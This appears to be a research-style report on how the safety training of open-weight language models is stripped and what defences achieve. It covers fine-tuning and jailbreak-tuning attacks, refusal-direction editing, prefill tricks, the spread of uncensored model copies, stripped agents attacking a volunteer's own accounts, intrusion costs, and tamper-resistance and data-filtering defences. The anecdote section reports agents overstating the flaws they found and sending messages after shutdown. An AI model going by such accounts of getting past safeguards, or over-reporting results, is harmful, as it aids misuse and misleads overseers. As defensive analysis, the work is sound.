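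One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker gains little by choosing the best method. The run-time attack was comparatively mild on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Harmless training also raised the mean score of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 0.35.

Of the five hardened models, only the one with a defence called TAR did clearly better, cutting the worst-case score by 0.12. But TAR also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score to about 18 per cent before any attack, against about 45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 24 when a second grader allowed for that. A company choosing a model would probably not accept that loss, and a criminal would download another model instead. A defence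 called CRL kept the model's ability intact, but the average score under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Under malicious attacks, four of the defences left the two chat models within 0.04 of their undefended harmfulness scores. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attack.

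The defences did better against a weaker attacker. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the training to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the data harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the score of one Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Full-strength training raised the score of every tuned model to at least 0.82. A defence like this could protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it does little against someone who is deliberately trying to remove the refusals.

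All of these models are small, so Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary check on two larger ones, with searches of 30 trials. Fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. Jailbreak-tuning, which they tried only on Qwen, gave 0.88 for the larger model and 0.89 for the smaller one. Two models and two attacks are thin evidence, but the results don't suggest that larger models are more resistant. Thirty runs at $200 each would cost $6,000, which is beyond RAND's OC1 budget but within OC2's. The actual cost of such short training runs was probably far lower.

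The exact scores depend on the grader. With a smaller grading model, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks instead of 0.85, and the TAR version averaged only 0.41. TAR therefore looks more effective with the smaller grader, but the choice of grader doesn't affect how much TAR damages the model's general ability.

### Tampering without further training

Many hobbyists remove a model's safety training by editing out its refusal signal, a method that none of TamperBench's nine attacks uses. Kuo and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two hardened versions of that model, one trained with TAR and the other with SEAM, a defence meant to break a model if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Both defences are designed for attackers who fine-tune.

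| Version of the model | Harmful requests answered, before | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5–13% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

The ranges cover three standard sets of harmful requests. SEAM barely helped against editing. TAR helped on all three sets, though on one it started at an unusually poor 29 per cent before the edit, which added only 4 points.

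Kuo and colleagues produced 96 differently edited copies of the model and counted a request as answered if any copy answered it, which made the attack look stronger than a single edit would. A randomly chosen copy of the SEAM model answered only 4 or 5 per cent of requests. But when they kept the ten copies that did best on a separate set of requests, they got answers to 70 to 96 per cent. A real attacker can do the same, since he has the model and nobody limits his attempts.

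Kuo and colleagues also tried the simplest run-time method, writing the opening of the model's reply. This raised the share of requests answered by the undefended 8-billion-parameter model only from 13 to 20 per cent on one test set, and by a 3-billion-parameter model from 16 to 37 per cent. They used a fixed opening and did not try to improve it.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also covers run-time tampering. It tested Qwen3.5-9B and two models with some protection. One was SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which had safety built into its original training instead of added at the end, and the other was a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One kind of attack combined hostile standing instructions with control over the start of the reply, and the other suppressed the refusal signal inside the running model. The attacks substantially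 increased harmful answers, and the safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning remained brittle. The study recommends that developers test for tampering through prompts, activations and weights before they release a model.

Newer models might be harder to strip of safety training. The developer of one editing method has reported that the older technique increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of earlier and later releases, using 972 harmful requests. After the older type of edit, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than its predecessor's. After the newer type, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one of the increases clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Young also limited each search to 100 trials, and an attacker who ran more might remove more refusals. So a developer can't assume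 that a newer model will resist editing.

### From specialist work to a cheap laptop

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News in spring 2026, quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice. He said that removing a model's guardrails used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do it. The program NPR described needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

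In a test with Alice, Financial Times journalists removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprints the newspaper's report of 25 May. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

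These demonstrations were much less careful than TamperBench. The journalists didn't publish a refusal rate or measure how much ability the models had lost, and Alice sells safety testing, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But they showed that people who don't research AI for a living can remove safety training, which TamperBench didn't try to show. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that this might once have taken a more informed and persistent person, but that it is now much easier for the average person.

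Google told the newspaper that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses models beforehand and holds back any it considers catastrophically risky unless it can reduce the risk. Meta can hold back a model only before publishing it. The developer of the program in the test said he had removed the safety training from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

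The $400 laptop can hold only a small model, and the strongest open-weight models need far more expensive machines to run, let alone edit. The same technique could still work on a bigger model if the attacker rents a bigger computer for a few hours.

### Strip once, download many times

A given model has to be stripped only once, because whoever does it can upload the result and everyone else only has to download it. This is the main difference between removing a weight-level safeguard and rewording a request to a hosted model, where each user has to get past the provider's protections separately. Permanent edits are also more dangerous than run-time tricks, because a file is easier to pass on. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), a report by a security company, still describes stripping as specialist work, which is hard to reconcile with the press tests, but adds that downloading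 a stripped model takes no technical skill.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) offers the best measure of this copying. The study searched a large model-sharing site with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5, a language model, sorted the 17,727 candidates and classified 12,360 as connected with removing guardrails. Only 3,471 were original stripped models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which store each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of harmful training data.

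On average, each original had more than two compressed copies, which let casual users run stripped models that they can't run at full size. The same researchers found 1,643 software projects whose applications included or recommended an uncensored model or used one by default. Someone who installs one of these applications may never have searched for a stripped model.

Several groups have counted stripped models, and their totals differ because they counted different things.

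| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News (NPR), May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" on one site | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
| ThreatDown, July 2026 | Models whose publishers used labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | 6,644, with 22 million downloads in 30 days |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026 | Keyword search and uploader lists, sorted by a language model | 12,360 entries, 3,471 of them original models |
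| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025 | Uncensored models among more than 700,000 on one site | 11,598 |
| Developer of one stripping program, May 2026 | Models made with his own software | Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads |

NPR's two figures imply that the number of models stripped by one technique rose tenfold in about two years. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study of uncensored models in cybercrime, used a broader definition and had already found nearly twice as many models as NPR a year earlier. The tenfold rise is therefore a poor measure of the total supply of uncensored models, some of which people had made by fine-tuning before the newer technique became popular.

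ThreatDown also counted new uploads by month. They rose from 75 in July 2025 to 254 in November and a peak of 822 in April 2026, followed by 561 in May and 611 in June. The twelve months from July 2025 to June 2026 account for 4,322 of the 6,644 models, or about 65 per cent. These figures may overstate the growth, because ThreatDown counted in July 2026 and would have missed older models that their publishers had since deleted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 872 new uncensored models in March 2025 alone, more than in any month of ThreatDown's series, so some of the rise may reflect a change in what publishers call their models.

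ThreatDown relied on the publishers' labels and didn't test whether the models would answer harmful requests. Some probably still refuse part of the time, and others may be badly damaged. The labels also miss models whose publishers removed the safety training without advertising it. The 22 million downloads average about 3,300 per model in a month, but this isn't the number of users. A server that fetches the same model every morning can add 30 to the count, and one enthusiast may try a dozen models in a weekend. The downloads also don't show what people did with the models, many of which are used for fiction, pornography or security research. The developer's figures are self-reported.

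Even if the true number of users is a small fraction of 22 million, it is far larger than the number of people who could have removed a model's safety training themselves. People with harmful aims now also hear about removal tools through ordinary recommendations. According to research by Alice that NPR cites, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended a program that removes them.

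Model-sharing sites could remove stripped models, which would at least make them harder for casual users to find, but so far the sites have been lenient. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 1,916 of its 11,598 models, about one in six, carried a warning that they were not for all audiences, and a warning doesn't prevent a download. The developer of the stripping program told NPR that he was working to keep it available even if the big sites take down the models made with it.

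## How well does a stripped model work as an agent, and what does it cost to run?

A stripped model can answer a harmful question and still fail at a break-in, because a break-in takes dozens of steps in a sensible order and a change of plan whenever a step fails. Leftover refusals also matter more over a long task. If a model still refuses 2 per cent of the time at each step, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through fifty steps without a refusal (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), although a harness that retries will recover most of the loss. The adversary therefore needs a model that can do long jobs and a computer big enough to run it.

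### The gap grows with size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ability refusal training was holding back by testing ten models before and after removing their safeguards. Five were from Meta's Llama-3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, and they ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

One test, WMDP, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, but they cover knowledge that a weapon-maker or hacker would need. The other test measured how often the model complied with 1,111 openly harmful requests. The researchers multiplied the two results to get the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is how much this number rises when the safeguards are removed.

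For the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent at 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful biology requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95 per cent. Using these round figures, stripping raises the product of accuracy and compliance from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

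The raw scores probably understate the growth. Random guessing among four options gets a quarter of them right, so a model that scores 55 per cent probably knew about 40 per cent of the answers, and one that scores 85 per cent probably knew about 80. On the other hand, Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product they use as a measure is too high if a model handles dangerous questions worse than harmless ones.

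They also tested the stripped models for lost quality on 100 trivia questions, with a language model as judge. Fine-tuning typically made the answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing out the refusal signal left quality almost unchanged.

Stripping a model may also do subtler damage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared ordinary and edited versions of Gemma and Qwen models on thousands of betting decisions that none of the ordinary models refused to make. The edited models bet on a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own decisions. An over-optimistic agent might report a break-in it hasn't achieved, though nobody seems to have tested this.

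None of these tests involves a long task. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5 on six levels of difficulty, from following instructions without tools to planning over many steps under lasting constraints. The open models did better than GPT-5 on the easiest level and equally well when a task needed one tool. GPT-5's clearest lead was in long-horizon planning, the skill a break-in needs most. The open models were unmodified, and stripping would at best leave their performance unchanged.

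### What extra training added to gpt-oss

An adversary with money could try to improve an open model as well as strip its safeguards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an adversary with good engineers, their own training data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. That budget starts at $1 million, the upper limit of RAND's OC3 category.

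The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version for biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared both versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, with o3's refusals removed for the biology tests.

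The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model passed the approximate expert score. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

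Training gpt-oss for hacking raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. The researchers also built five simulated networks in which an agent has to chain many steps together. No model, including o3, got through any of them without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either, because 74 per cent of the time the model didn't try to use it. Most failures had little to do with security. The agent wasted time on slow commands, made badly formed tool calls, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working.

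Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. A well-funded group could afford that when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it also used its own best training methods, which few adversaries could match. The hacking result may be too low because the simple harness, unlike newer attack frameworks, could not divide work among several agents.

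The result is also more than a year old, and developers have since worked hardest to improve general agent skill, for ordinary customers. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash with open weights. According to OhmyNews' *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시*, it scored highest among the models compared on CyberGym, a security benchmark, but only 30.0 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 43.3. An adversary who spent a million dollars on a model's hacking skill in 2025 would probably have done better to wait for a newer free model.

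### A hundred agents against their owner

In September 2026, newsletter writer Shrivu Shankar had about 100 agents running stripped open-weight models try to break into his own online accounts for five hours. He said he wanted to find out how vulnerable he was. The agents had his name and no inside information.

The agents got into five accounts. Three were on old side projects and hackathon demonstrations that he had built and left online. The agents searched almost everything he had hosted and found mishandled credentials and pages that let a visitor see another user's records. Shankar called these attacks fairly unsophisticated, but the agents had to find the projects first. They got into the other two accounts by guessing passwords, using his old logins and public collections of leaked passwords. One of those passwords had never leaked, but the agent worked it out because it was a slight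 variation on others he had used.

The agents also found his phone number and home address by comparing several people-search sites, which was easier than he had expected. They found no previously unknown flaws in anyone else's software, and they didn't get into his main email account, password manager or bank. He fell for none of their 16 attempts to trick him, which included comments and meeting requests, but he admitted he would probably have clicked on one if its link had looked normal.

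The agents were noisy and sometimes wrong. He received more than a dozen emails about password resets he hadn't requested. The agents claimed to have found six software flaws, but three had no real effect or were unconvincing. He found the agents rather cautious at first, even with their refusals removed. Some of their messages reached him after he had shut the machines down, because the agents had scheduled them earlier.

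The test had one willing target, who knew what was coming and wrote up the results himself. It didn't compare the stripped models with unmodified models, closed models or a human attacker, so we can't tell how much of the result came from stripping and how much from using 100 agents. Few people have a decade's worth of abandoned websites for an agent to search, and a company's mail server would be a very different target. Shankar thinks the agents were far worse than most human hackers. Still, they needed very little direction, and an adversary could easily repeat the exercise for every employee of a company until they found one with an old password still in use.

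### Buying, renting or paying a host

The models in these tests don't fit on a home computer. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Even at one byte per parameter, it takes up 552 gigabytes, about 35 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses only 13 billion of them for each word fragment it produces, according to the hosting company Doubleword. That makes it quick, but the computer still has to keep all 284 billion available.

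An adversary who wants to use a model of this size can buy data-centre graphics processors, rent them by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the model. Shankar rented processors at $7 each per hour. His test used 30 processor-hours, so it cost $210, or $42 for each account compromised.

| Option | Cost | Who handles the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Buy processors | Worth considering against continuous rent of about $61,000 a year per processor; electricity and upkeep are extra | Only the owner |
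| Rent processors | $7 an hour each, or about $4,700 for two running day and night for two weeks | The customer, on the rental company's machine |
| Pay a host | By the amount of text processed, with nothing to pay when idle | The host |

Paying a host is usually cheapest because many customers share the machines. Shankar guessed that a shared service would have cut his bill to a fifth, or about $42. But a host handles every request and could refuse some or report the customer. Most hosts also offer only the ordinary model, with its refusals intact. An adversary who strips a model and runs it on a rented machine avoids that supervision, and the higher price mostly buys privacy. The rental company still has a customer record and payment details.

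### One intrusion, priced

CrowdStrike counted roughly 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion by a China-linked group, which ran its agents mostly on DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security. Tokens are the words and word fragments that providers bill for. At V4.1 Flash's price of $0.15 per million input tokens, that many would cost about $210.

Hardly anyone would pay that much, because most of what an agent sends is its own history, which providers discount. If each step adds the same amount of new text, then new text makes up 2/(n + 1) of everything the agent sends over n steps, or about 4 per cent after fifty steps. Agents also start afresh and stored text expires, so 10 per cent is a more cautious assumption. The bill then falls to 140 × $0.15 + 1,260 × $0.003 ≈ $25.

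The table gives the same calculation for other prices. The September 2026 rates for V4 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. All the DeepSeek figures use off-peak prices, and the company charges double during peak hours.

| Model and seller | No caching discount | 90% of input discounted | All input discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek | $210 | $25 | $4 |
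| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | $924 | $120 | $31 |
| V4 Pro, Doubleword | $1,848 | $349 | $182 |

Doubleword's full price equals DeepSeek's peak rate, but Doubleword charges 10 per cent of that price for stored text, while DeepSeek charges 3.3 per cent. The discount on stored text therefore matters about as much for an agent as the full price.

Output tokens add a little to the bill. OhmyNews notes that an agent often reads hundreds of tokens for every one it writes. At a hundred to one, the intrusion would produce 14 million output tokens, which cost $8.40 on V4.1 Flash. A more serious gap is that CrowdStrike counted only the planning agents, and the agents that carried out the tasks would have used more. If the true total were ten times as large, the discounted bill would still be around $250. The estimate of 1.8 cents per million tokens, excluding output, is fairly close to the 2 to 4 cents implied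 by Check Point's figure for ARTEX.

Prices for open models vary a great deal. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 companies selling V4.1 Flash on 8 October 2026, with input from $0.018 per million tokens. In late November the input price on one marketplace rose from $0.03 to $0.15 within two days, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Between June and September 2026 DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's off-peak price for new input by about half and its price for stored text sixfold, which raises the discounted bill for this intrusion from $65 to $120. Shankar's guess that results like his will cost less than $5 within a year may be right, but it depends on smaller models improving as well as on cheaper computing.

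### What each adversary can afford

All of these bills except Doubleword's undiscounted one are within the $1,000 that RAND allows its lowest category. The man with the grudge could pay for Shankar's whole test out of a month's wages. He would have more trouble setting up rented servers and connecting a harness to them, which takes some technical confidence. He would also leave a payment record, which he may not have thought about. Running a small stripped model on his own laptop avoids both problems, but the model is likely to go off track in a long task.

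Computing is a minor expense for a criminal group. At the full V4.1 Flash price, $1 million would pay for the input to about 4,700 intrusions of the size CrowdStrike measured, counting only the planning agents. The group would run out of worthwhile targets, and of people to turn stolen access into money, long before then. It could also keep its work private by renting two processors for two weeks, which would cost less than half a per cent of its budget, though a large operation would need more of them. Shankar's method cost $42 per account, so it would be profitable if the average stolen account were worth more than that, but his rate came from a target with unusually many forgotten websites.

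These sums are negligible for a state. Renting two processors around the clock for a year costs about $123,000, just over 1 per cent of the $10 million that RAND allows for a single OC4 operation. If an intelligence service bought its own machines, it would do so mainly to keep its requests away from outside companies.

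## Can protection inside open weights be made to last?

Most adversaries can afford to run an open-weight model with its safeguards stripped, so running costs won't deter them. Researchers have tried making the safeguards harder to strip and keeping the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Defences meant to preserve a model's refusals have mostly failed quickly once other researchers attacked them. Leaving biology texts out of the training data has worked much better, though the method doesn't transfer easily to hacking.

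### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), resisted TamperBench's attacks slightly better than its rivals but badly damaged the model's general ability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which starts with an ordinary safeguard and adds up to 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks. Each round fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The program then measures how much dangerous ability the copy has regained and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

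In slightly simplified notation, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many such attacks. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked copy still does badly on the dangerous subject. R is the retain loss, which is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its activations stay close to what they were before this training. λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of T and R. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1. If λ₂ were zero, a model with random weights would be a good solution.

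The defence eventually held for all 64 steps of the attack when T rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words. The more obvious choice for T is to reward the model whenever the attacker's training goes badly, but this taught the model to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered.

They then attacked protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, run for 500 steps by default. The table gives scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing gets 25 per cent, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

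| Subject | Undefended model | Best other defence, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR kept the attacked models' scores close to random guessing, but lowered their general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It protected refusals much less. After fine-tuning, jailbreak attempts succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time on an ordinary model and 63.9 per cent on the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, and was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that the developers hadn't simulated.

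### Self-destruction and resistance to editing

SEAM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, instead prepares the model so that training on harmful text pushes the weights in the opposite direction from training on harmless text. Each step of harmful training should therefore make the model less competent.

The trap worked poorly when Kuo and colleagues tested it. After fine-tuning, the SEAM version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 73 per cent of harmful requests, against 77 per cent for the undefended model. Editing out the refusal signal does not trigger the trap, because it involves no training. In a separate test, this edit lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent.

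Kuo and colleagues therefore proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, in May 2026, which applies TAR's idea to editing. Each round of training removes the refusal signal from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the edited copy would be worse at producing harmful text. On a small Gemma model, ART cut the share of harmful requests answered after editing from 93 to 49 per cent. The protected model also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, while the original refused none.

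| Version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 74% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43% | 67% |

An attacker will use whichever method works better, so the higher figure in each row is the one that matters. It falls from 99 per cent for the undefended model to 67 per cent for TAR with ART, so the best combination still lets through about two harmful requests in three. The TAR model here answered 83 per cent of requests after editing, but another TAR model from the same researchers answered only 26 per cent on the same benchmark, so the outcome probably depends a good deal on how the defence is trained.

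### Why thousands became several hundred

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of steps a safeguard survives before the harmful behaviour returns. Developers claimed their safeguards survived thousands of steps, but the independent tests that Casper and colleagues reviewed found that they survived several hundred. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same work, Casper put the figure lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

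Part of this gap probably comes from different units, because developers often count training examples instead of steps. Each step uses a batch of examples, so with batches of 16, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. A developer who claims 10,000 examples and a critic who finds several hundred steps may be describing much the same defence.

The rest has more to do with who is attacking. Developers test the attacks they have thought of, and often train the defence on only a narrow class of those. Outsiders try other data, settings or methods. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a safeguard withstood one kind of tampering but failed against another. Tamirisa and colleagues added an attack to their tests whenever they found one that broke an early version of TAR, which is good practice but can't cover attacks that nobody on the team has imagined.

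Defences that survive several rounds of hostile training usually make the model much less knowledgeable and fluent. The data-filtering study left TAR out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Hostile training easily uncovers what a model already knows, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the model from the start. The team, from EleutherAI (a research group that trains open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released its results in August 2025.

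The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, some using the full collection of text and others a filtered one. To build the filter, they had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. The strict filter discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

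The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when the answer options were hidden, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when a dangerous subject comes up, lowered the scores slightly further.

The filtered models resisted attack best, with more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than in any comparable study they knew of, and the models still scored well below the unfiltered model. Harmless training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

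Casper called the study a proof of concept in his talk. The models were small, were not trained for conversation, and were tested only with questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The team stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so there was not much expertise for filtering to remove. Anthropic reported findings on filtering similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues, but OpenAI found its own filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, and note that developers publish too little about them for a proper comparison.

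### What a filtered model can still do

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 biology questions that a layperson could answer only with the abstract of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

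The study played down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that anyone with a search tool that finds dangerous information could read it himself and would gain little from the model. O'Brien (2026) withdrew that argument in the autumn of 2026 in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. He thought he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in summer 2025. He wrote that he can program and still gets "tremendous uplift" from agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, someone who has found the right papers but can't turn them into a plan could get real help from an agent that reads them. O'Brien now worries that his study gave too optimistic a picture and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution.

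It is unknown how much filtering limits an agent that can search. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, but they know of no direct test. One reader replied to O'Brien that a clever enough model might not need the papers, because it could work out the missing facts from the general chemistry and physics it had kept. Current models may not be inventive enough for that, but the objection gets stronger as they improve.

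Hacking skills are harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Dangerous knowledge about pathogens appears in a small share of documents, and a coding assistant can do without it. An agent that breaks into a server has to read code, find mistakes in it, run commands and work out why they failed, and programmers need a coding assistant to have the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. O'Brien would like to try removing offensive security knowledge while keeping ordinary programming skills, and he points out that he had expected filtering biology to be difficult too.

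The gpt-oss experiments give a reason for doubt, because much of that model's weakness at hacking was a lack of general skill, which no developer would want to filter out. TAR lowered scores on WMDP's computer security questions, but those test what a model knows about hacking, which may be a poor guide to whether it can hack. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has announced a Kimi model with reduced hacking ability, though O'Brien thought its results on the company's own tests looked weak.

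### Refusing and not knowing

EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the study, that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors. Someone who has the weights of a model that refuses only needs to remove the refusal behavior, but if the model's training data was filtered, they have to teach it the missing knowledge, which takes good material and enough training.

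But refusal has advantages for everyone else. A model can refuse a request for a weapon and still help a vaccine researcher with the same virus, while a model trained on filtered data lacks the same knowledge whoever is asking. The strict filter also removed many harmless documents, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A developer can adjust refusals in the last weeks before a release, but may not discover that a filter let too much through until after months of training, and fixing it could mean starting again.

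Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text with toxic and harmful material removed, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that rudeness or a willingness to help with crime takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anything, whereas it can't guess a laboratory protocol. If that is right, filtering would do little against scam messages, harassment or fake reviews, which any fluent writer can produce.

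In the study, filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted attacks better than either did alone. Some researchers have also tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a model stripped of its safeguards would confidently give wrong answers. According to Casper and colleagues, this false information so far generalises poorly and can disrupt the model's knowledge of related subjects.

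### When the attacker has an assistant of his own

A safeguard that was awkward to remove used to have some value even when removal was cheap, because few people knew how to do it. An attacker had to prepare data, set up a training job, notice when it went wrong and try again. Coding agents can now do most of this. O'Brien uses them to run his own training experiments, and an attacker could do the same. If agents supply the skill, the only remaining barrier to tampering is the price of computing and data.

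The computing needed for these attacks is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models needed about 1.3 × 10^19 operations (6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens). A rented processor running 3 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 12 hours, at a cost of about $80 at the $7 an hour that Shankar paid for his test. This is a rough estimate, but Casper and colleagues also think that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues themselves concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

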